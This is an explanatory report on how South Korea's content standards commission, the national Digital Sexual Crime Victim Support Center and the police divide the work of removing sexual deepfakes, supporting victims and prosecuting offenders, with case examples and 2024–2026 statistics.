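# How South Korea's online content regulator works with the Digital Sexual Crime Victim Support Center and the police on sexual deepfakes

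## What the regulator, the victim support center and the police can each do

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video to which someone has added a real person's face or body without consent. Three public bodies in South Korea deal with these images. The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC, "the Commission") reviews online content and seeks its removal or blocking. The Digital Sexual Crime Victim Support Center ("the Center") helps victims get images deleted. The Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea ("the Institute") runs the Center under the gender equality ministry. The National Police Agency investigates the people who make and spread the images.

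All three came under pressure in August 2024. *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* (Kim) dates the start to 19 August, when the first of a series of cases came to light at universities. Schools were soon affected too. The education ministry counted 617 victims in schools between January and 6 September, 588 of them students, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study of the response in Gyeonggi province. *Placing Survivors First* (Hwang, Han and Kim, 2025), a report for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes how offenders in the university cases took photographs from victims' social media accounts, used AI to turn them into sexual videos, and shared these with the victims' names, universities and addresses on anonymous services such as the messaging app Telegram. Of the 1,807 people the Center helped over deepfakes in 2024,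 92 percent were in their twenties or younger. Teenagers made up about 80 percent of that year's suspects, according to Human Rights Now (2026), a Japanese NGO whose members visited the Korean agencies in September 2025.

### The Commission

The Commission's founding statute, the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission* (English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute), provides for nine members. The President appoints all nine, three on the recommendation of the Speaker of the National Assembly and three on the recommendation of an Assembly committee. Public money pays for the work of members and staff, but they have civilian status, and they act only on content that is already online. Human Rights Now links both the civilian status and this limit to concern for freedom of expression. About 40 of the roughly 250 staff work on digital sex crimes,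 in a bureau that dates from 2019.

The Commission's main tool is the correction request. Members first decide whether the content is illegal under Article 44-7 of the Network Act, the main Korean statute on online information. Sexual deepfakes fall under the article's ban on obscene material. The Commission must normally let the affected party comment before it makes a request, but it can skip that step if the matter is urgent, or if a hearing would be clearly pointless and nobody knows how to reach the party.

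The decree that implements the statute, the Ministry of Government Legislation's *방송통신위원회의 설치 및 운영에 관한 법률 시행령* (법제처, 2018), sets out what happens next. The request goes to the service provider or the message board's operator and can call for deletion, access blocking, or the suspension or closure of a user's account. The recipient must tell the Commission without delay what it did. The provider, the operator or the user has 15 days to object. The Commission then has 15 days to consider the objection, and no second objection is allowed.

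When a page sits on a foreign server whose owner won't cooperate, the Commission asks Korean internet providers to block it, and the page stays up for everyone outside Korea. In March 2016, in a case unrelated to sexual deepfakes, the Commission asked a government data center and eight companies, including KT, SK Broadband and LG Uplus, to block North Korea Tech, a website about technology in North Korea. Martyn Williams, a British national living in the United States, sued, and the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the request as it applied to that site (서울행정법원, *시정요구 처분 취소 청구의 소*, 2017). Although it was called a request, the court treated it as an administrative act that it could annul, and the statute obliges the Commission to tell those affected how they can appeal or sue.

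The Commission cannot punish a company that ignores it. It can only ask a separate, ministry-level regulator to order the company to refuse, suspend or restrict the content, as the decree allows. That regulator was the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) until October 2025 and is now what UNDP calls the Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC).

Article 21 of the statute gives the Commission the power to review content and request corrections. Under Article 25, when the Commission decides that a binding measure is necessary, it must ask the KMCC, the ministry-level regulator, which then issues the order. The UNDP report by Hwang and colleagues is inconsistent on this point. One passage says the Commission issues "an official order" to platforms, while a footnote and a worked example correctly say the KMCC does. Human Rights Now wrongly says the Commission fines platforms up to 3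 percent of their revenue for deliberately leaving illegal sexual images up. Article 21 does not include this power among the Commission's duties, and Hwang and colleagues correctly attribute fines to the KMCC.

Few cases get as far as an order. Commission staff told Human Rights Now that they usually begin by asking a company to remove the material voluntarily, and that Commission members take up the case if the company declines. They said companies comply about 97 percent of the time, and Korean companies almost always do when the material involves a digital sex crime. These figures come from the Commission itself and don't measure how many copies remain elsewhere.

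The Commission's findings also matter under the Telecommunications Business Act. Article 22-5 requires platforms to delete or block illegal sexual images without delay once they learn of them through a report or deletion request. A platform that can't tell whether an image is illegal may ask the Commission, and must delete or block it if the Commission finds that it is. The Commission also makes hashes of images it has found illegal. These are digital fingerprints that let a computer recognize a file, and the larger platforms must use them to catch new uploads.

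Speed is the other difficulty. The decree provides for two regular meetings a month, plus extra ones when the chair thinks they are necessary, and a majority of the sitting members must attend for a meeting to make a decision. Subcommittees of up to five members can share the work, and until September 2025 one of them dealt only with digital sex crimes. Electronic review lets members look at a case and vote online without meeting. Together with staff who work around the clock, this makes it realistic for the Commission to aim to decide a case and send a request within 24 hours. Companies then take about another day to delete the material, according to Human Rights Now.

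In February 2026 a new law extended the same shortcut to eight other kinds of content, including drug dealing, illegal gambling and financial fraud. Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Act on the Establishment and Operation of the Broadcasting and Media Communications Commission* (2026) describes this extension and calls the shortcut the "written resolution procedure". Members still have to vote, so the shortcut can't be used when no members are in office.

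On 1 October 2025, the KMCC replaced the KCC and took over media functions from the science ministry. It has seven members, up from the KCC's five, according to MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *BMCC* (2025) uses a different English abbreviation for the same body. The KCSC became the Korea Media and Communications Standards Commission on the same day, but its English abbreviation is still KCSC.

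This was a legal change as well as a change of name, because a new statute replaced the founding Act. Two weeks later, the KMCC's acting chair, Ban Sangkwon, told the National Assembly that his agency was newly established. The division of powers over sexual deepfakes seems unchanged, since Hwang and colleagues describe it under the new names just as the old statute had it, with the Commission reviewing content and the KMCC issuing orders. An amended Network Act that took effect on 7 July 2026 now requires large platforms to adopt their own policies on illegal and false information, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains in *불법·허위조작정보 유통 방지를 위한 정보통신망법 시행령 국무회의 통과* (2026).

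### The Center

In September 2017, after a rise in cases involving hidden cameras, the government announced a package of measures against digital sexual violence. The Institute opened the Center as a project on 30 April 2018, with 16 contract workers and 740 million won. The Center's English name was then the Advocacy Center for Online Sexual Abuse Victims. Before the Center opened, victims had to track down their own images or find someone else to do it.

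The Center gained its legal basis later, in two steps. In 2021 the victim support provided for in Article 7-3 of the Sexual Violence Prevention and Victims Protection Act became one of the Institute's many statutory duties, but critics doubted that this was enough for a specialized and growing service. After the surge of 2024 the National Assembly added Article 7-4, which requires the state to set up a national center within the Institute. In April 2025 the gender equality ministry relaunched the Center under that article as the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, alongside regional centers in all 17 provinces and major cities.

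The Center provides deletion support, which means its staff look for a victim's images, ask sites to delete them, and keep watching for new copies. Victims can apply themselves, or a spouse, parent, child, sibling or representative can apply for them. Staff can act without an application when the images show minors or when investigators ask. The 2024 amendments also let the Center seek deletion of victims' personal details, such as the names and addresses that often circulate with deepfakes. The state may recover the cost of this support from the offender.

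The Center can request deletion but can't order it. However, Article 22-5 requires platforms to act on requests from certain bodies, including the Institute, which runs the Center. Platforms within reach of Korean law must therefore act on the Center's requests, and the KMCC can fine them if they deliberately don't. These platforms include Google and X, which have offices in Korea. Domestic sites usually delete the material within 48 hours.

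Many sites on foreign servers give no contact details or don't respond. The Center writes to these sites and their hosting companies to explain that the images are illegal and that the Korean government is watching the case. It can also refer a site to the police or ask the Commission to block it. Human Rights Now heard that work through American channels, mainly on images of minors, had raised the deletion rate on US servers from zero to 40 percent. It also heard that distributors had since moved to servers in third countries.

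The Center's resources have not kept up with its workload. In 2024 it had a budget of 3.475 billion won and 39 staff, 31 permanent and eight on contract. It had had 39 staff every year since 2021, down from 67 in 2020, when most were on temporary contracts. Between 2021 and 2024, the annual number of deletion cases rose from 169,820 to 300,237. The 2024 total works out to roughly 7,700 cases per employee, counselors included. Hwang and colleagues report that by August 2025, after the relaunch, the budget had risen to 4.359 billion won, but the staff only to 41. They note that checking this material still takes human judgment and exposes staff to burnout.

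### The police

The police investigate sexual deepfakes under the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. Article 14-2, added in 2020, makes it a crime to edit or synthesize images, video or audio of a person, against that person's will, in a form that could arouse sexual desire or cause sexual shame. Making or distributing such material now carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Distributing it online for profit carries at least three years in prison.

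If the victim is a minor, much heavier penalties can apply under the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses. Producing sexual exploitation material carries five years to life in prison, and possessing or viewing it carries at least one year.

The National Assembly amended these laws on 26 September and 14 November 2024. Before the September amendment, prosecutors had to prove that the maker of a deepfake intended to distribute it, so people could avoid conviction by claiming they had made it for private use. The amendment dropped that requirement and raised the penalties. It also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view a sexual deepfake. The maximum penalty for this is three years in prison or a 30 million won fine.

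The amendments also expanded undercover investigation, which police could already use in cases with child victims. According to 백 and 박, police can now also work undercover in cases with adult victims, and in urgent cases officers who conceal that they are police may start first and get approval afterwards. These changes are probably more useful than the longer prison sentences against closed Telegram rooms, which investigators have to enter before they can see anything. The amendments also provide for the confiscation of criminal proceeds.

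The police have one firm duty on removal. Article 38-2, which the Assembly added to the child protection statute in 2024, requires them to ask the Commission without delay to have sexual exploitation material of minors deleted or blocked. The article doesn't cover images of adults. For those, police pass what they seize to the Commission so that it can act, and they can ask for a whole site to be shut down or blocked. The Commission decides whether to block in every case.

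Before the surge, legal powers often did not lead to results. In 2023 police closed or shelved 144 cases under Article 14-2. They sent 71 to prosecutors and suspended 55, or 38 percent, nearly always because of problems with the suspect rather than a witness. The suspension rate for digital sex crimes as a whole was 11 percent. Kim takes this as a sign of passive policing. Anonymous foreign platforms may also explain part of the difference, since even a committed investigator cannot advance a case without an identifiable suspect.

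Kim also notes that police must in principle notify a minor's legal representative about the investigation, and that some young victims give up on reporting once they learn their parents will find out.

Specialized police cyber units now handle these cases, with 125 dedicated investigators according to Human Rights Now. They can identify and arrest a suspect, but public prosecutors, who are separate from all three bodies, decide whether to charge.

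| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Receives reports | The Center, the Commission and the police |
| Requests deletion | The Center directly; the Commission by correction request; the police through the Commission |
| Decides on blocking | The Commission; internet providers carry it out |
| Issues binding orders | The KMCC (until October 2025 the KCC), after the Commission's review |
| Investigates | The police |
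| Prosecutes | Public prosecutors |

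## How a victim's report moves between the three bodies

Hwang and colleagues describe one deepfake case that involved all three bodies. A woman they call Ms. A found that someone had merged her everyday photographs with sexual images and was circulating the results as Telegram stickers, the small pictures users send in chats. She reported it to the Center.

Victims reach the Center by phone or through a message board on its website, where they submit their application and the addresses of any pages they have found. Staff secure a copy of the image, which they need to search for other copies. The Center's software compares visual features such as color and scene patterns, so it can recognize resized or watermarked images. The software covers about 310 sites, according to Human Rights Now. Staff search other sites by hand, trying to guess which sites and titles the offender would choose, according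 to The Asia Business Daily's *A Night-and-Day Battle Against Digital Sexual Crimes* (2025).

In Ms. A's case, the search led to an outside website where people had both made and shared the images. Staff immediately asked the site's administrator and its hosting company to delete them. The Center needs only the victim's application to do this, whether or not police are investigating. It used to send foreign hosts its written proof of illegality only when police were investigating. It dropped that condition after May 2025, when the United States passed the Take It Down Act, a law against sharing sexual images without consent, and foreign platforms began setting up contact points for requests.

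Hosts can still refuse removal requests. Some told the Center that the main body parts weren't visible, or that nothing identified a specific person. A hosting company may not realize that a title identifies the victim, even if everyone in the victim's circle would.

Meanwhile the Commission carried out an emergency review of the images that looked illegal. When the Center requests such a review, it passes on the evidence it has gathered, especially the page addresses. The victim's consent matters less here, because the Commission can act on illegal content without a complaint from her, and before anyone has identified a suspect or won a conviction. The Commission may decline to act if nobody could identify the person in the image. In Ms. A's case, the review led to a rare KMCC order requiring service providers to block access. Hwang and colleagues don't report whether the stickers also disappeared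 from Telegram.

The Center doesn't offer counseling in person, so it put Ms. A in touch with the regional center near her workplace, which arranged counseling, medical help and legal advice. Meanwhile, her case went to the police and prosecutors, who began trying to identify the offender. Hwang and colleagues don't say whether the police and prosecutors succeeded. The Center kept watching for new copies, as it does for at least three years in every case, and it sends victims interim, annual and final reports on the results.

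### Consent and the police

Hwang and colleagues also do not say whether Ms. A agreed to the transfer to the police. A similar case that the Institute published in 2025 is clearer about what the victim wanted. ZDNet Korea retold it in November 2026 in *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* ("One day I became a deepfake victim"). A friend told the victim that a sexual image with her face was going around a Telegram chat room. She asked the Center for counseling and deletion support and gave it the room's address, which staff used to obtain the image. The Center then connected her with investigators and a regional support agency because she wanted to report the crime to the police.

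For adults, reporting to the police appears to be the victim's choice. This seems to be a matter of practice, since Article 7-3 of the victim protection statute specifies who may request deletion but has no rule on consent to a police referral. But Park Sung-hye, who heads the Center's deletion team, told The Asia Business Daily that most people are afraid to call because they think contacting the Center means reporting a crime. She urged people to call even if they only suspect that a deepfake exists. The Center can search for copies before anyone has found one.

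Investigators also send cases to the Center. When they ask it to delete images, it needs no application from the victim, but the law requires it to keep records of the material so that deletion doesn't destroy evidence of the crime. By contrast, when police refer a case in writing to the separate center run by the city of Seoul, staff there ask the victim to fill in the paperwork before they begin.

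### Other ways to report

A victim can report directly to the Commission through its website, by phone or on the messaging app KakaoTalk. She gives a description and the page address, with screenshots if necessary. Foreigners can use the service too. Staff told Human Rights Now that they handle 50 to 60 requests for help a day. This route is quick for someone who already knows where the image is, but the Commission mainly regulates companies. A victim who wants someone to search for other copies or arrange counseling still needs the Center.

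It is also less clear when the Commission informs the police. Human Rights Now says in one passage that the Commission's emergency team notifies them as soon as a victim comes forward, and in another that the Commission shares information when necessary. Neither passage mentions the victim's consent. A victim who wants the images removed without an investigation may therefore have more control at the Center.

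Victims can report to any police station, and a specialized unit takes over the investigation. Police can't delete anything themselves, and the handover can go badly, as it did in a November 2026 case. Someone had posted photographs of a high school girl with sexual insults, though the photographs were real and not deepfakes. 김 (2026), in *여고생 딸 사진이 SNS서 성희롱⋯삭제 요청하자 "평일에 신고하세요"*, recounts that the girl's mother texted the emergency number 112 on a Saturday night. Police replied that they had no emergency deletion function and that she should collect evidence and visit a station on a weekday.

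She found the number of the Seoul police's cyber duty room herself. Police initially said the 112 operator had given it to her, then admitted this was untrue. An officer in the duty room told her he had requested deletion and that it would take about a day at best. She then applied on the Commission's website, though nobody had told her she could go to the Commission directly. By the time the post came down, it had about 100,000 views, 30,000 more than when she first saw it.

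The 1366 hotline is meant to spare victims this kind of search. The national women's emergency line runs day and night, and since late 2024 it has also been the single number for advice on digital sex crimes. The gender equality ministry's plans for 2025 brought the support agencies together under the hotline, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes, Government Also Supports Deletion of Victims' Personal Information* (2025). As of early 2025, the Center's deletion staff didn't work through the night. Counselors on shift took urgent requests, looked for the images and passed them to the deletion team. Park described getting out of bed at 2 a.m. to deal with them.

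Students and soldiers who don't trust their school's or unit's complaint procedure can also go directly to the Center, which has contacts at the education and defense ministries for such cases.

The sources found so far don't give a full breakdown of how many Commission reviews began with the Center, the police, victims or the Commission's own monitoring. Hwang and colleagues report that, as of 2024, the Center had sent the Commission 18,767 cases for possible blocking. The Center handled roughly 300,000 deletion cases in 2024 alone, so it evidently deals with most of them without the Commission. Police told Human Rights Now that deletions through their work with the Commission and platforms rose from 13,802 in 2021 to 54,243 in 2024. About 100 people also monitor the internet for the Commission. These figures use different units and periods, so they can't be added up or used to calculate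 each source's share.

### When the victim is a minor

Since 2021 the Center has, without waiting for a request, looked for sexual exploitation material of minors (people under 19 in Korean law) and asked sites to delete it. It also refers these cases to the police on its own initiative. The legal definition of this material includes images in which a person is clearly recognizable as a minor, so it can cover deepfakes. Because the Center acts without a request, a teenager may have less control over her case than an adult has, especially as police normally have to inform her parents or guardian.

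This kind of monitoring led to one of the Center's largest successes, although Hwang and colleagues don't describe it as a deepfake case. Staff noticed that an illegal adult website was repeatedly distributing sexual exploitation material of minors. They saved evidence from the site and referred the case to the regional police. Investigators then asked the Center to help identify victims. The Center shared its evidence and supported victims who took part in the investigation.

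The servers and the operator were both outside Korea, so the National Police Agency worked with foreign agencies, including Homeland Security Investigations in the United States. The authorities shut down 18 illegal adult websites and caught their operators. The same evidence supported both removal and prosecution. The case is the clearest example of why the Center and police need each other, since the Center can't arrest anyone and, as Hwang and colleagues note, police may struggle to act before a victim comes forward.

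Minors can also contact the Center through D4youth, a counseling channel. In its first three years, D4youth counseled 1,283 people, mostly minors, and reported 13,201 online posts or messages that solicited them for sexual exploitation, according to *'디포유스' 3년간 아동·청소년 등 1283명 상담…성착취 유인정보 1만3201건 신고* (송, 2026).

The Center's newest AI system supports its work with minors. According to Jung's *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (2026), the system collects posts around the clock using about 220 keywords, analyzes text and images together, and gives staff an assessment with reasons. If a staff member approves, it fills in the information the platform or authority needs, and the whole request takes about a minute. Images stay blurred unless someone has to look at them.

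The average number of cases per worker per day rose from 20.8 in 2025 to 202.1 with this system. These cases involve suspected sexual exploitation material of minors, so the increase doesn't mean that the Center handles adult deepfake victims' requests ten times faster. Total output grew less than output per worker, presumably because fewer people now work on these cases. The Center processed 96,210 of them between April and September 2026, against 45,438 in all of 2025, which is a little over four times as many per month. The system monitors 14 platforms, and the Center wants to extend it to 139 by 2027.

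### How often removal works

The Center helped 10,637 people in 2025, 3.2 percent more than the year before. About three quarters were women, and 77.6 percent were in their teens or twenties, according to the Institute's annual figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes* (2026). The number of new victims fell 10.3 percent, but the number returning for continued help rose 26.3 percent.

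The Institute counts deepfakes under "synthesis and editing." The number of victims in that category rose from 1,384 in 2024 to 1,616 in 2025. Of the 2025 victims, all but 35 were women or girls, 749 were teenagers, and more than half (871) had already been receiving help before 2025. Another count found that the Center helped 1,807 people over deepfakes in 2024, presumably using a different definition.

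The Center handled 318,020 deletion cases in 2025, but it told reporters that 28.5 percent of its deletion requests went unfulfilled that year. If that rate applies to all the cases, about 227,000 succeeded. The Straits Times' *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026) therefore overstates the Center's results by treating 318,020 as the number of images taken down. The 28.5 percent rate covers every kind of sexual image the Center deals with, and there is no separate figure for deepfakes. There is little sign of improvement, since the Center said in early 2025 that about a quarter of videos couldn't be deleted each year.

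Most of the difficulty is with sites hosted abroad. At least 95.5 percent of the sites whose server location the Center could identify were hosted outside Korea. Of the 26,658 sites the Center analyzed, 70.8 percent were hosted in the United States, followed by Australia and the Netherlands with under 6 percent each.

Illegal sites made up 51.6 percent of deletion cases, search engines 25.3 percent, and social media 13.5 percent. A successful request to a search engine probably removes the search result but leaves the image on the original site. This can still help victims, because the image becomes harder to find in a search for their name.

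When a site won't cooperate, the Center sometimes goes to a company that the site depends on. In one case, it found that an illegal site had registered its domain through a Canadian company. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped persuade the company to cooperate, and about 17,000 images came down. This approach can remove far more images than individual deletions, but it takes negotiation and suits sites with many victims better than one person's images in a private chat.

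Deleting one page at a time also does little to stop a site that reposts the same video. The law sets penalties for refusing to delete content, but an official at the gender equality ministry admitted that they had almost never been imposed, as Kim Ji-Hye reported in *Even after deletion, it went back up* (2026). Some sites open new routes around a block as soon as it takes effect.

### Who gathers the evidence

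A victim who wants a prosecution needs more than a list of pages, and must do much of the work of finding clues and giving them to the police. Lee Eun-eui, a lawyer who represents victims of sexual crimes, told ZDNet Korea that police rarely start investigating on suspicion alone, even when a victim thinks she knows who did it. Lee added that some victims hesitate to take legal action because they doubt the punishment or compensation will match the harm and the effort.

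The Center advises victims to keep page addresses, screenshots and messages, and helps them organize the material for a police report. It can also refer them to legal and medical services. One woman in the military told The Straits Times that after deepfakes of her circulated in 2024, she received money for a trauma diagnosis to use as evidence in court, and that she couldn't have managed the legal process alone. The Center helped her more with the prosecution than with removing the images, which were on encrypted apps that its specialists couldn't reach.

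This help addresses only part of Lee's criticism. The Center can document the image and where it appeared, but usually only the platform or the police can identify the person behind an anonymous account. In 2025, 3,088 of the people the Center supported couldn't identify the offender, 21.1 percent more than in 2024. The Institute attributes the rise partly to AI tools for making and editing images. These tools let a stranger make a deepfake from a public photograph without contacting the victim, who may then have no messages or shared history to give the police.

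Proving that an image is fake is usually easier. Police have software that normally produces a result within ten minutes. Its reports aren't admissible as evidence, so officers use them mainly to guide their investigations. In many cases they don't need the software, because the offender has labeled the image a deepfake.

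## The emergency response of August to December 2024

The Center was dealing with a rise in sexual deepfakes well before the public alarm. Between 1 January and 25 August 2024, 781 deepfake victims, 288 of them minors, asked it for help, according to The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024). It recorded 423 deepfake cases in all of 2023.

On 27 August the police announced a special crackdown to run until the end of March 2025. They had counted 156 deepfake cases in 2021 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Agency*. Regional cyber units would trace the makers and distributors, and officers assigned to schools would gather information and teach prevention.

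The next day the Commission's chair, Ryu Hee-rim, presented its own plan. Counselors on the 1377 hotline would take reports of sexual deepfakes around the clock. The Commission would more than double the staff monitoring Telegram and other large social networks. It would use electronic review more, so that material could be deleted or blocked within 24 hours, and would immediately refer malicious distributors to the police. Ryu also wanted a council with Korean web portals and with Telegram, Facebook, X, Instagram and YouTube, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7... In Consultation with Platforms"*. He planned to use it to press the companies to remove or block material voluntarily.

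### The Seoul hotline

Also on 28 August, Ryu and the mayor of Seoul, Oh Se-hoon, signed an agreement on deleting sexual deepfakes. Until then, staff at the city's support center had to submit evidence to the Commission with each deletion request. The agreement linked the two organizations' systems so that staff could send many requests at once, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City and Korea Communications Standards Commission Jointly Respond to Deepfake*. The city and the Commission called this link a hotline and promised deletion or blocking within 24 hours.

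The promise covered reported deepfakes that had spread from closed chat rooms to pornography sites or other social networks, but not images still inside a closed room. Bulk requests save time mainly for the sender, because the Commission still has to review the material. The link could therefore speed up removal only if reviewers kept up with the requests.

This link was with the city's own center, the Seoul Digital Sexual Crime Safety Support Center, so the agreement did not directly help victims who had gone to the national Center. The city also opened a chat service called Deepfake SOS, where two support officers explained how to report a deepfake and collect evidence. At the time, AI searched for victims' images and counselors reported what it found, but the city planned to automate the whole process.

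On 30 August the government set up a cross-ministry task force. 백 and 박 list the police, the gender equality ministry and the KCC (the ministry-level regulator) among its members, but not the Commission or the Institute. The Center formed a deepfake team that took reports every day of the year.

### The channel with Telegram

On 1 September the Commission urgently asked Telegram to remove 25 digital sex crime videos. Telegram deleted all 25 and apologized, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram deletes 25 urgent removal requests from KCSC... Also conveys an apology*. Telegram also gave the Commission a dedicated email address. The Korea Times (2024) reported that police were making preliminary inquiries at the time into whether the company had abetted deepfake crimes. The threat of a criminal case may have contributed to Telegram's response.

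The Commission also wanted a hotline to Telegram. Its staff met Telegram representatives in person on 27 September, and three days later it announced that Telegram had promised to remove sexual deepfakes immediately, according to The Korea Times (2024). Telegram also agreed to a hotline, regular working meetings and cooperation with the police. Between 3 and 25 September, it removed 148 items of sexual exploitation material at the Commission's request, according to Telangana Today's *Telegram pledges zero-tolerance policy against deepfake pornography*. That number is small compared with the thousands of correction requests for sexual deepfakes that the Commission made every month that autumn.

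The police established their own cooperation with Telegram in October. They say this helped them catch the leader of a group known as the "vigilante group" in January 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*.

### The announcement of 11 September

On 11 September the Commission announced closer cooperation with the police and other agencies, building on its new channel with Telegram. The Commission had agreed on much less with the Institute than with the police, although the Asia Business Daily's *KCSC "Protecting Deepfake Victims' Human Rights... Strengthening Cooperation with Police"* also mentions the Institute prominently.

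The Commission and the police had agreed to strengthen the collection of digital evidence and to use the contact with Telegram to help investigations. In cases already under investigation, they would seek to have the offender punished as well as the images deleted.

The Commission planned to start with the Seoul hotline and then expand its cooperation to organizations such as the Institute, covering deletion and other help for victims. It announced no date for this expansion and no linked system for the Institute like the one Seoul had just received. When the Commission reviewed its progress early in 2025, it still listed cooperation with victim support organizations among the measures "proceeding as planned."

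The Center had worked with both the Commission and the police since it opened in 2018. It gave investigation and legal support in 203 cases that year and in 3,826 in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Shadows of the AI Era... 'Deepfake' Sexual Crimes Increase 20-Fold* attributes much of this rise to hotlines connecting the Center with police and prosecutors. Investigators also send it cases with five or more victims so it can delete the images.

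In schools, too, cases were more likely to reach the police than a deletion service. Of the 434 cases that schools reported between January and 6 September, 350 went to investigators and 184 to deletion support, according to 백 and 박. But in a November survey of 2,145 middle and high school students, more chose deletion (85 percent) than a fast investigation (74 percent) as a form of help victims need.

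### The government plan of 6 November

The task force's joint plan of 6 November contained 29 measures on punishment, platforms, victim protection and prevention, several of which needed changes to criminal law. Platforms would have to block harmful content and process removal requests within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The government also wanted to fine platforms more readily when they failed to stop illegal content from spreading.

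The plan would raise the number of people monitoring social media from 12 to 26, according to ABC News' *South Korea fights deepfake porn with tougher punishment and regulation*. ABC News doesn't name their employer, but the increase matches the Commission's promise to more than double its monitors. If they work for the Commission, the increase Ryu had announced in August was still only a plan ten weeks later. At a National Assembly forum on 5 September, KCC official Shin Young-gyu had called the Commission's monitoring staff insufficient and said doubling it would make prompt processing possible, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms*.

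The gender equality ministry had announced that the Center would hire more deletion staff and operate 24 hours a day. A National Assembly committee approved 4.7 billion won on top of the government's proposed budget of 3.2 billion, but the budget committee did not approve the increase. The Center therefore started 2025 with about 200 million won less than it had in 2024, though its budget grew later in the year. In 2024, its 16 deletion workers had each handled about 18,760 cases.

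백 and 박 write that the issue faded from public view after the president's declaration of martial law, his impeachment and the change of government.

### Results for removal

The Commission made 1,519 correction requests for sexual deepfakes in August 2024. It averaged 3,789 a month from September to December, about 2.5 times as many, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Measures Against Deepfake Sexual Crime Videos Lead to 2.5x Increase*. The 2024 total was 23,107, up from 7,187 in 2023. Roughly two thirds of the 2024 requests came in the last four months of the year.

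Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway. Requests had been almost doubling every year, from 1,913 in 2021 to 3,574 in 2022 and 7,187 in 2023. Another doubling would have meant about 14,400 in 2024. The remaining 8,700 or so roughly reflect the combined effect of the surge and the emergency response. The two are hard to separate because requests rise both when offenders post more deepfakes and when monitors look harder for them.

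More requests also don't necessarily mean more images disappeared. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* reported that Kim Byung-joon, who leads the Commission's proliferation prevention team, said at a forum held by Amnesty International Korea that overseas sites rarely comply and the Commission has no practical way to compel them. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the 97 percent compliance rate that Commission staff gave Human Rights Now, unless that rate includes Korean internet providers that blocked pages. The Commission's published results also omit how long each case took, so they can't show how often it met its 24-hour target.

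In September 2025 the Commission told the lawmaker Cho Incheol that it had nine staff dedicated to reviewing digital sex crime content, only one more than in 2021. But the average number of cases reviewed per day had risen from 136 in 2020 to 347 in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant*. For nine people, 347 cases is almost 39 each per day.

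Despite the headline, these nine people review content, while the August promise was about monitors, the staff who search for it. The data can't show whether the Commission doubled the number of monitors. They do suggest that extra monitors, or bulk requests from Seoul, would have sent more work to roughly the same small group of reviewers. The Commission asked for more public money for specialized staff when it published its results.

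### Results for prosecution

Police received 964 reports of deepfake sex crimes between 1 January and 25 October 2024, more than half of them after the crackdown began. They apprehended 506 suspects, 411 of them teenagers, including 78 who were too young for criminal punishment, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year*. Only 23 suspects were held in custody, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*.

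English-language reports often confuse these figures. ABC News wrote that police had detained all 506 suspects. CNN (2025) reported 23 arrests from 964 cases, which makes it look as if police had caught almost no suspects.

Reports fell from an average of 17.57 a day in the week of 7 to 13 September to 2.86 a day in late October. Police attributed the drop to their arrests. Fading news coverage may also have contributed, since publicity encourages victims to check for images and report them.

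The annual figures are less clear. Official crime statistics show 550 offenses in 2024, up from 168 in 2023, according to 백 and 박. The 2024 figure covers the whole year but is lower than the 964 reports, probably in part because the statistics list deepfakes of minors separately, as sexual exploitation material. Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, reports 548 deepfake cases for 2024 and 52 for 2022. The 548 is probably the number of teenage suspects, since police counted exactly 52 teenage suspects in 2022.

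By the time the crackdown ended on 31 March 2025, police had apprehended 963 suspects, 669 of them teenagers, and detained 59. They had apprehended 267 between January and August 2024, before the crackdown began, according to 설 in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. The monthly rate of apprehensions therefore roughly quadrupled.

UN Women's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Address Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) gives a much bleaker picture, with only 59 convictions from 1,423 reported cases, or 4.1 percent. It attributes these figures to the Korean police. The last period in its chart runs from August 2024 to March 2025, and police detained exactly 59 people during the crackdown in those months. UN Women therefore appears to have mistaken detentions of suspects under investigation for court convictions.

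A broader crackdown on digital sexual violence ran from November 2024 to October 2025, overlapping with the first by five months. Police received reports of 1,553 false-video offenses, 35.2 percent of all 4,413 cases. Under a wider definition that includes deepfakes of minors, there were 1,827 cases. Police solved 1,462 of these and apprehended 1,438 suspects, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025).

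The Korea Herald reports that police counted deepfakes of minors under both false videos and child exploitation material. However, the four categories of offense add up to 4,413, so each case seems to appear only once. If so, the wider definition adds 274 deepfakes of minors to the 1,553.

According to the police release, teenagers made up 47.6 percent of the 3,557 suspects in the whole crackdown, which works out to about 1,690 people. The Korea Times gives the same percentage but puts the number at 1,761, which would be 49.5 percent. The share was higher among deepfake suspects, at about 62 percent, or 895 people.

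Police solved 80 percent of deepfake cases in this crackdown. In 2023 the arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48 percent, according to NPR (2024). The two rates may be defined differently, but the gap between them is the strongest sign that investigations improved. The September 2024 amendment to the criminal law probably also helped.

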